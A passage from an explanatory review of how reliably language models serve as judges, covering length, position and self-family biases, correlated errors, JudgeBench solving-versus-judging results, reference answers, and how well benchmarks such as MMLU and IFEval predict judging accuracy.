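Much of the gain also comes from ties. Under the full method, the judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of the decisions. A judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent but couldn't help anyone choose between summaries. Most of the ties concerned coherence and fluency. On informativeness, the two open judges named the same winner in both orders on 54% to 69% of pairs, while the two proprietary judges did so on only 12% to 40%. The open judges were more decisive, but nobody knows whether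 they picked the summaries that readers would have preferred.

### How shared and opposite biases affect agreement

A shared length bias produces agreement of its own. Suppose each of two judges picks the longer summary in 74% of pairs and their choices have nothing else in common. They will agree on

0.74² + 0.26² = 0.62

of the pairs. Cohen's kappa does not remove this agreement, because it corrects only for how often each judge chooses each system. If either system is equally likely to have written the longer summary, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.23. With the 57% that Zarei and colleagues found after equalizing the lengths, agreement from this source falls to 51% and kappa to 0.02. A team that compares an open judge with a proprietary one should therefore also check their agreement on pairs of similar length.

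Position bias can raise or lower agreement between two judges regardless of what the summaries say. On pairs that neither judge can decide, they will agree if both default to the same position and disagree if one defaults to the first and the other to the second. With the article first, DeepSeek strongly favoured the first position and GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured the second, while with the article last both favoured the second. Moving the article to the end could therefore raise their agreement on single-order comparisons without improving either judge. Running each pair in both orders removes this effect, because an undecided pair then becomes a tie for both judges.

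The judges still disagreed somewhat after Zarei and colleagues combined the verdicts from both orders, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.52 for the six pairs of judges. They ranked the summarizers broadly alike, but the choice of judge could still change an individual system's win rate a lot. GPT-4o-mini gave Qwen3-235B a win rate 13 to 16 points above the average of the other three judges, while gpt-oss-120b gave it a win rate 10 to 15 points below. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b would have lowered Qwen's win rate by about 20 points.

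Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests if they make the same errors. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten open-weight judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth 3.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.391 for a panel of nine, which makes it worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, or 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Choosing judges from different families did not make their errors independent in the first of these studies.

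### Length and formatting in larger judges

In a separate test, Soumik (2026) compared the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B with four proprietary judges, including GPT-4o and Claude. His paper, *Judging the Judges*, shares its main title with the study by Thakur and colleagues. He built pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set of 50 pairs, the second answer was a longer version of the first, about 178 words instead of 64, with no new facts. In another set, both answers had the same content, but one used headings, bullet points and bold type and the other was plain prose.

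Each bias score below is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the longer or formatted answer, minus the share on which it picked the other answer. The last column shows agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, counting ties.

| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | +0.44 | +0.40 | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 65.0% |
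| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 63.5% |

Llama and GPT-4o agreed with people equally often, but Llama had a strong preference for padding and GPT-4o had none. A team that chose between them by agreement rate alone would miss this difference, and switching from GPT-4o to Llama could move its wordiest system up the ranking. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Llama would leave the length bias about the same and reduce the formatting bias.

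With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers may be noise. The scores also depend on the prompt. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step first, GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. However, all five judges could recognize when extra length was useful. Given a complete answer and the same text cut to about 40% of its length, they picked the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

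A preference for formatting is a bias only if readers don't share it. Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the formatting pairs and picked the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o, 73% for Llama, 83% for Claude and 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people are a small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but Gemini picked the formatted version far more often than either of them did. The bias was generally strongest on maths, coding and factual questions, where headings and lists may help readers, and weakest on creative writing.

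Soumik reports almost no position bias, with scores of at most 0.04, but he measured it with two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie when ties are allowed. His scores therefore need not contradict the Guardian experiment. In his MT-Bench results, order did matter for real answers. When he ran both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, Llama's ties rose from 14 to 67 out of 400, so at least 53 of its verdicts had depended on the order.

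Order swapping does not always help, either. On MT-Bench, it raised Llama's agreement with people from 65% to 68%, but on LLMBar it lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3%. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a tie was often the right answer there. In LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as an error, even if the judge had picked the better answer in the first order. Counting a tie as half a win would reduce this penalty.

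### Preference for related models

A judge may also favour text from its own family of models. This is hard to measure, because the judge may rank that text highly simply because it is good. To separate favouritism from quality, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four open-weight families judge each other's answers to 194 prompts in both orders. For each family, they compared the support its answers got from their own family's judge with the support the same answers got from the other three. Support is the average result per comparison, with a win counting as 1 and a flipped verdict as one half.

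| Family | Support from own judge | Support from other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Comparing different judges on the same answers separates bias from answer quality. The more obvious calculation, which compares how one judge treats its own family and the others, made Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. A lift of 7 or 8 points is enough to turn a narrow loss into a win, as it nearly did for Yi.

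Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. The judges assigned each token of a relative's answer a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other answers. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference, the effect shrank by 61%. That does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make a text both predictable and highly rated. The judges were also old models and very sensitive to order. Swapping the answers flipped 55% of verdicts overall and 79% of Gemma's. Each flip counts as neutral, so the preference may be larger on pairs that the judges could decide.

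Other results are less uniform. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same kind of comparison and found lifts of 3.8 points for a Gemma judge and 2.6 for a Llama judge, but −2.8 for a Qwen judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, calculated ratios that exceed 1 when a judge gives related models too much credit. Llama Maverick's ratio was 1.20 on programming tasks and 0.72 on medical conversations. GPT-5's was 11.91 on programming, so proprietary judges can have this problem too.

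*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that judges from two proprietary families, GPT and Claude, favoured answers from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Three people rated each of 5,364 answers, and the study estimated how much higher each judge scored answers from its own family than other answers that people had rated equally good. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, but the average scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by no more than that. Most judges favoured their own answers less on summaries than on open questions.

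Only one judge in the Guardian experiment, gpt-oss-120b, graded its own summaries. With the article first, it gave them a win rate of 55.1%, and the other three judges gave them 55.3%, which suggests that it didn't favor its own work. But two of those three judges also came from OpenAI, so this comparison would have largely missed a preference that all OpenAI models shared.

### Similar mistakes and better answers

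Family names are only a rough guide to which models are alike. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity by how often two models choose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong ones. They calculated it like kappa, except that chance agreement depends on the models' accuracy. If two unrelated models each get half of a set of ten-option questions right, they would both be right on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the questions and make the same mistake on 0.5 × 0.5 / 9 = 3%, so their chance agreement is 28%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.44.

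Nine open-weight judges then marked free-text answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. The remaining correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was weaker for the largest judges. The likely reason is that a judge without a key relies on its own knowledge, so it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

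Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, argue that much of this kind of preference is justified. They had 11 open-weight judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual and programming tasks with known solutions. On questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer, it was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

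Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose it has the right answer on 96 of 100 such questions. If it picks itself on all 96 and on three of the other four, then 96 of its 99 choices of itself are correct, but it misses three of the four cases in which the other model was better. Those few cases matter a great deal to anyone testing whether a new system has overtaken the judge. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem substantially. Chen and colleagues tested only a model's preference for its own answers on tasks with a right answer, so their result offers limited reassurance about how a judge treats summaries by related models.

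### Open judges from the family under test

Researchers who develop training methods usually start from an open-weight model, often a Llama or a Qwen, so a proprietary judge normally comes from a different model family. If they replace it with the best open model they can run, they may well pick a larger model from the same family as the one they are testing, and so introduce a preference for that family that the old judge did not have.

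How much family preference distorts a result depends on what is being compared. If every system started from the same base model, the preference applies to all of them and partly cancels out. If the comparison is with human-written summaries or another family's outputs, it can raise the win rate directly. In *TokenRatio*, Llama 3 70B judged a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, so a second judge from another family was needed to check for this effect. That judge, DeepSeek-V3, gave the DPO version a slightly higher win rate, so family preference probably did not inflate the result much. The MMLongCite check with a Qwen judge was similarly reassuring.

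A judge may be related to the model it evaluates even if their names differ. Chen and colleagues used judges that DeepSeek had made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of its own reasoning model, so each of these judges has ties to two families. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's medical answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did, but the study could not separate shared style from a model's preference for its own answer.

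Open weights make the problem easier to investigate. A team that has the parameters on its own machine can calculate the probability the judge assigns to each output, as Awuni and colleagues did. If the judge assigns much higher probability to one system's outputs than to another's, the team can regrade the same pairs with a judge from an unrelated model family and see whether the winner changes.

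## JudgeBench and whether a judge must be able to solve the task

Biases from length, order and family preference matter most when two outputs are about equally good. When one output is right and the other wrong, a judge can also fail because it doesn't know the answer. If judging a task requires the ability to solve it, an open-weight model that is worse than GPT-4o at maths will also be a worse judge of maths, whatever its biases.

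### Pairs with one right answer

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on questions with known answers. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The rest are reasoning puzzles, competition maths and programming problems. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and checked every response automatically. They kept the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly only some of the time, and paired a right response with a wrong one. This gave them 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on programming.

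Because one model wrote both responses, they are similar in style, and a judge cannot find the right one by picking the better-written response or one from its own model family. A wrongly formatted answer could still have revealed which response was right, so Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check the responses and dropped those on which it disagreed with the automatic checker.

Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders. It scored a point if it picked the right response both times, or picked it once and declared a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as random guessing, but a judge that tossed a coin each time would pick the right response twice on only 25% of pairs. A judge would score 50% if its preferences were arbitrary but did not depend on the order.

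### The same models as solvers and judges

Tan and colleagues also had four of the models answer the questions themselves. All figures are percentages.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (open) | 57.7 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
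| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 37.5 | 64.3 |

(The paper lists 67.9% as Llama's score for solving the reasoning questions and 63.3% for maths. These must have changed places, because 67.9% is 38 of the 56 maths questions but not a whole number of the 98 reasoning questions.)

Overall, judging accuracy was close to solving accuracy for three of the models and 7 points higher for Gemini. In coding, however, every model was 14 to 38 points worse at judging programs than at writing them. There are only 42 coding pairs, but the gap is large and always in the same direction. A bug may be hard to spot by reading, even for a model that would not have made it. In maths, the models were better at judging than at solving, though for Llama the difference was a single question.

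Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o were practically tied as judges, but the test was slightly unfair to GPT-4o because the pairs were built from questions that it found difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8% when Tan and colleagues tested it on 270 more pairs built from its own responses.

A judge's score depended more on whether it reasoned at length than on whether it was open-weight. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model trained to reason before it answers, scored 73.1%, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, reached 80.9% at its highest setting.

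The close match between solving and judging is weaker evidence than it looks, because similar totals do not show that a model judged well on the same questions it could solve. The judging prompt also required each model to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, so solving the question was part of the judging task.

### Open judges on JudgeBench in 2026

Open models have improved a great deal since then. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight judges on 17 datasets, including JudgeBench, and reports two accuracies for each judge. The first is the judge's accuracy when simply asked which response is better, which is 93.5% for Kimi K3. For the second, the judge compared the responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and a statistical model trained on labelled pairs turned these comparisons into a verdict. Kimi K3's accuracy with this method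 is 80.5%.

| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 90.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7 trillion | 71.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 billion | 66.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109 billion | 59.7% |

These scores come from 154 pairs, so Kimi K3 and Qwen3.6-27B are only four verdicts apart. Size was again a poor predictor of score, since a model with 4 billion parameters beat one with 1.7 trillion.

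The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024. Cao and colleagues showed each pair in one order only, so guessing gives 50% instead of 25%. They also started from 617 pairs, which suggests that they included nearly all of those built from Claude's responses. Judges have still improved. If a judge is right on 93.5% of pairs in each order, it must be right in both orders on at least 87%, which is higher than any model's score in 2024. Some of the gain may come from models training on JudgeBench, which has been public for two years. The study included no proprietary judges, so it cannot show how open judges compare with them.

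### Judging by solving again

There is a simple argument for why knowledge should matter when a verdict depends on correctness. Without a reference answer, the judge has nothing to compare a response with except what it would have answered itself. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns this into a model. The judge solves the question privately, is right with probability c, and accepts a response if it matches its own answer. If there are k possible answers and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, it accepts

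a right response with probability c, and a wrong one with probability (1 − c) / (k − 1)

In this model, a judge improves only by getting better at the task. With ten options and c = 0.6, it accepts 60% of right responses and about 4% of wrong ones. With c = 0.9, it accepts 90% of right responses and about 1% of wrong ones.

Real judges differ somewhat from this because they can also follow the reasoning in a response. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes models that solved a problem but misplaced the first error in another solution, and models that recognized a correct solution to a problem they had failed to solve. *S2J* (2025) found that models with similar solving ability judged about equally well, but often misjudged responses to problems they could solve.

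### Grading questions the judge can answer

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, compared solving and judging question by question. Eleven judges, including Llama-3.1-405B, marked the answers of three weaker models as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, Llama's F1 score was 88.8 on questions that it could answer itself and 32.7 on those it could not. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts.)

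Most of that gap could arise even if the judge knew nothing. Questions that the judge can answer tend to be easy, so the weaker models usually get them right too. Suppose 80% of the answers are right on questions the judge can answer, and 20% on questions it can't. A judge that accepted every answer would have an F1 score of 89 on the first group and 33 on the second. The judges did lean toward accepting answers, and Llama accepted 20 percentage points more MMLU-Pro answers than were right.

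Lin and colleagues therefore controlled for whether the graded answer was right. The remaining correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. Their conclusion that the two abilities are largely independent is too strong, because correlations between yes-or-no outcomes look small even when the effect is large. For example, if a judge can solve 70% of the questions, and grades 85% of answers correctly on those and 60% on the others, the correlation is only 0.27, about the same as Llama's 0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

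When the judge received its own earlier answer as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. This may explain why Tan and colleagues, whose judges wrote their own answers first, found such a close match. But giving a judge its own answer risks making it reject correct answers when its own is wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved grading only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions.

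### What a reference answer changes

Giving the judge a correct answer is a cleaner test of whether missing knowledge is the problem, because the questions and responses stay the same. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 business and finance questions with full answers. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each response right or wrong.

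The table shows how closely two of the judges agreed with the human consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa. In the pairwise task, each pair had one correct response and one incorrect response.

| Judge and task | Could the judge answer? | No reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pairwise | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, pairwise | yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
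| Llama 3.3 70B, pairwise | no | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, one response | yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, one response | no | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one response | yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one response | no | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Giving Llama a human reference raised its kappa for single responses from 0.13 to 0.69 on questions it could not answer. The difficulty of the questions cannot explain this increase, so the judge must have lacked the answer rather than the ability to compare. *S2J* supports this conclusion, since all its models judged about equally well when the prompt included the true answer.

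Each row covers different questions for the two judges, so Llama matching GPT-4o in most rows does not mean it is as good a judge overall. Llama answered 46% of the finance questions correctly and GPT-4o 68%. A team that switched from GPT-4o to Llama without supplying references would have a judge that could not correctly answer 54% of those questions itself, instead of 32%. With human references, the switch would matter much less.

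Reference answers need to be checked, but a human doesn't have to write them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges given its verified answers as references reached an average kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human answers and 0.46 with no references. Deliberately wrong references lowered the average to 0.21. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions were wrong or badly reasoned.

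A good reference can also make the choice of judge less important. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a set of puzzles written by people, had two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol grade the same answers. No system's score changed by more than 1.6 points between judges. With an earlier, incomplete set of references, Claude Opus 4.8 had favored Claude models by 1.4 points, but this advantage disappeared once the references were complete. All three judges were proprietary, but complete references should also help a team that wants to use an open judge.

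### Stronger and weaker models under the same judge

A judge that relies on its own answers also distorts comparisons between systems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

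Kim and colleagues then graded all the other models using one model's answers as the answer key. This overestimated the accuracy of models that were less accurate than the one that produced the key, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of more accurate ones.

Suppose, for example, that the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 of the same 80. Both are wrong on the other 20 questions and give the same wrong answer on 12 of them. The judge accepts those 12 answers along with the 60 right ones, so the weaker model scores 72. A stronger model gets 90 right, including the judge's 80. The judge rejects the other 10 right answers but accepts 6 wrong ones that it shares, so the stronger model scores 86. The gap between the two models' scores is therefore 14 points, though the real gap is 30.

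An open judge some months behind the best proprietary models would therefore tend to underrate the newest systems, which are often the ones a team wants to measure. Choosing a judge from another family only partly helps, because more accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

This is a simulation in which no model read or graded the responses. A prompted judge might correct its own wrong answer after reading a good explanation. But the nine open judges that Goel and colleagues prompted also favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, so the effect is probably not just a product of the simulation.

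### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. The judges should then have passed responses that matched the new reference and failed those that gave the original answer.

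Many judges relied on their prior beliefs instead of the reference. The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement reference was an answer to an unrelated question. Accuracy fell from 96% to 36% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 93% to 35% for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 98% to 50% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%, and that of Qwen3-30B in its reasoning mode from 99% to 85%. More plausible replacements lowered Llama's accuracy less, from 92% to 79%. When the new reference matched the judge's prior belief, accuracy hardly changed, so the judges were able to follow the instructions.

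Both open and proprietary judges had this problem, though it was much smaller in the newer reasoning models. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not reliably help. On SciQ with unrelated replacements, this prompting increased the accuracy loss from 49 to 66 points.

Judges are sometimes right to overrule a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify a wrong reference and still grade the response correctly. Overruling is more dangerous when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. Lee and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring on this point, because the judges followed the reference more closely on questions about facts that change quickly.

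### Summaries and open-ended dialogue

Judging a summary is different because the article is in the prompt. The judge must read carefully to check factual consistency, but it does not need to know the facts beforehand. That fits the results of *FineSurE*, in which Llama3-70B checked summaries for factual errors almost as well as GPT-4o. If an article contradicts what a judge learned in training, the judge may mark a faithful sentence as an error, or accept a sentence that is true but not in the article. Lee and colleagues' work on swapped references suggests this possible weakness, though they tested only question answering.

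Other qualities have no right answer. For example, whether a summary should include one more detail depends on what the reader wants. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on about 84% of their comparisons of single qualities, such as which response was more specific, but on only 66% when the quality was the correctness of the final answer. Disagreements about open-ended responses may therefore often be about which qualities matter most, and a more knowledgeable judge would not settle them.

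The same 21 judges also compared pairs of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH dialogues. For the 15 judges with at least 24 billion parameters, accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 60% to 94%. Agreement with the human labels ranged from 56% to 73% on summaries but only from 60.5% to 64.2% on HH. Gemma-3-27B was 27 points behind Kimi K3 on JudgeBench but less than half a point behind on HH. Noisy labels probably limit how high any judge can score on HH.

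Across the 15 judges, those that scored higher on JudgeBench also tended to agree more with people on summaries, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.52 for HH. Newer models tend to be better at both, so this need not mean that judging summaries requires solving hard problems. The pattern also does not hold for small models. Qwen3.5-4B scored 81% on JudgeBench but 34% on summaries, which is worse than guessing, though much of this may be because unreadable verdicts counted as errors. General ability may predict even less when the verdict depends on a policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found no benchmark that consistently predicted how well models judged safety.

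Some requests in open-ended dialogue have a right answer. For example, a reference answer might have prevented GPT-4's mistake on 7 plus 2. A team can pick out such requests and supply checked answers for them.

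## MMLU and IFEval scores set against judging accuracy

Researchers often choose a judge without testing how well it judges. Lin and colleagues note that researchers tend to rely on a model's question-answering benchmark scores or leaderboard rank, and assume that a model that gives good answers can also grade them. When the judge is open-weight, papers sometimes cite its score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, or IFEval, which tests instruction following, though neither benchmark includes any judging tasks.

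### What the two benchmarks measure

MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school maths to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing at random would get about 25% right. Global MMLU is a version in many languages.

IFEval gives a model requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a formatting rule. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used it specifically to avoid relying on a model judge. IFEval has two prompt-level scores, which count a reply only if it meets every constraint, and two instruction-level scores, which count each constraint separately. Each pair has a strict version and a loose one, which forgives slips such as an extra opening line. If every request had three constraints and a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each, its instruction-level score would be 90% but its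 prompt-level score only about 73%. Papers should therefore specify which IFEval score they report.

Citing MMLU in support of a judge assumes that judging takes a lot of knowledge. That is reasonable when one answer is right and the judge has no reference, as on JudgeBench, but a judge of summaries needs less knowledge because the article is in its prompt. Citing IFEval assumes that a model that can stay under a word limit will also apply a grading rule such as "ignore length". This assumption is harder to justify, because a word limit applies to the model's own output, not to how it evaluates someone else's.

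A model's MMLU score can also barely change when its behavior changes a lot. In "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena", fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations raised its MT-Bench score, as judged by GPT-4, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but raised its MMLU score only from 35.2% to 37.3%.

### Knowledge scores and safety judging

Alloula and colleagues compared benchmark scores with judging accuracy in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They had 13 open-weight and proprietary judges decide whether texts were safe, and measured accuracy against human labels. The first dataset had 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The second had 194 English prompts containing slang or references to events after July 2024, which most of the judges were unlikely to know. The third had 1,000 items sampled from Sorry-Bench, where the judge decides whether a response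 complied with an unsafe request.

The comparison with benchmarks excluded three judges that had special training in safety, so the correlations are based on at most ten models. The benchmarks were a shortened version of MMLU, Global MMLU and IFEval. No benchmark predicted judging accuracy on all three datasets. The two knowledge tests came closest, with average correlations of 0.62 on the multilingual prompts and 0.68 on the prompts about recent events. IFEval scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy on any of the judging tasks.

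Ten models are too few to establish much. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = 0.62, z is 0.73, and with ten models the standard error is 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.90. For 0.68, the interval is 0.09 to 0.92. Even if all 13 judges had counted, the interval around 0.62 would have been 0.10 to 0.87. Knowledge could therefore be almost irrelevant to judging safety or an excellent guide to it. With 50 models, the interval would shrink to between 0.41 and 0.77.

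These intervals are probably too narrow, because the ten models came from only five companies and models from the same company tend to resemble each other. Only four of the ten were open-weight, and two of those, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B, had 70 billion parameters or more.

The result for IFEval is also weak evidence. With ten models, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 to be significant, so if the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would miss it about 70% of the time. Alloula and colleagues also excluded any evaluation in which at least 2% of a judge's verdicts were unreadable, which ruled out Llama 3 8B and the proprietary GPT-5-nano. They left the remaining unreadable verdicts out of the scores. These exclusions are sensible for measuring judgment, but they remove the errors that good instruction following would most obviously prevent.

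The judges' accuracy on one dataset only weakly predicted their accuracy on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of the worst judges of the multilingual prompts and the best judge of the prompts about recent events. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. This limits how strongly any benchmark score can correlate with accuracy across the datasets. If accuracy on two datasets is uncorrelated, no single score can have a correlation above 1/√2, or 0.71, with both. The correlations between the datasets were weak rather than zero, so the limit is somewhat higher, but the benchmarks' correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 are respectable by this standard. A team that relied on the benchmarks to choose a judge for one particular dataset could still choose a poor one.

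One of the paper's counterexamples is Tiny Aya, a model with 3 billion parameters that had the highest Korean score on Global MMLU but was the worst judge of the Korean prompts. It is surprising that such a small model would beat GPT-5.2 on a knowledge test, so the problem may be with the benchmark scores.

### Two leaderboards that did predict judging

The strongest evidence that general benchmarks can predict judging comes from a different kind of model, the fast decision model, which reads a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 of these models. Two public leaderboards, the Jev Decision Index and S1MB, rank them on general decision tasks, none of which involve judging a model's output.

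Subramanian averaged each model's accuracy on three judging benchmarks, JudgeBench, LLMBar and RewardBench 2. This average correlated at 0.96 with the Decision Index over 12 models, two of them from outside the main group of 14, and at 0.95 with S1MB over nine. The 95% interval around 0.96 is 0.86 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong even with so few models.

Some of the correlation's strength comes from very weak models. Decision Index scores ranged from 16.3 to 68.0, and Kev-0.8B, which scored lowest, judged at close to chance level. Without it, the correlation drops to 0.90. Subramanian also calculated the correlations excluding all three Kev models, because the leaderboards listed later versions of some of them, and got 0.89 for the Decision Index and 0.78 for S1MB. The S1MB figure is based on six models, and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.97.

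The leaderboards also had several advantages over MMLU and IFEval. As in a judging task, the model reads a text and chooses between given options. The Decision Index covers 53 datasets, so luck with any one of them has little effect on a model's score. The judging benchmarks mostly have a right answer, whereas a safety verdict depends on a policy that people can write differently. Because Subramanian averaged over more than 1,000 judging items, the accuracy figures are less noisy than those from 194 prompts. The paper acknowledges that some decision models may also have had training data in common with the leaderboards.

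The 0.96 therefore should not be applied to MMLU and general instruction-tuned models. The result does suggest that a benchmark is more useful for choosing a judge if its tasks resemble judging.

Even these leaderboards left out things that matter in a judge. Subramanian gave wrong responses a note saying that they had passed a check against the reference solution. The note reversed 23% of Jev 1.14's correct verdicts but none of DReX-Max's, although the two models were less than 3 points apart on accuracy. Jev 1.14 scored 60.2 on the Decision Index, and DReX-Max scored 66.6.

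### Why correlations shrink near the top

A team choosing a judge usually compares a few strong candidates, and a benchmark predicts judging accuracy much less well among them than across a range that includes models close to guessing. For all 12 decision models, the correlation between the Decision Index and judging accuracy is 0.96, but it falls to 0.82 for the seven highest on the index and 0.49 for the top four. The model with the highest index score, pplx-decider, was the third-best judge.

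The legal tasks discussed earlier had the same problem near the bottom of the scale, where bunched scores lowered the correlation. Suppose the correlation over all models is r, and the candidates' benchmark scores have a standard deviation u times as large as that of all models. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among the candidates is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

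A correlation of 0.80 across all models falls to 0.55 among candidates whose scores are half as spread out, and to 0.32 when they are a quarter as spread out.

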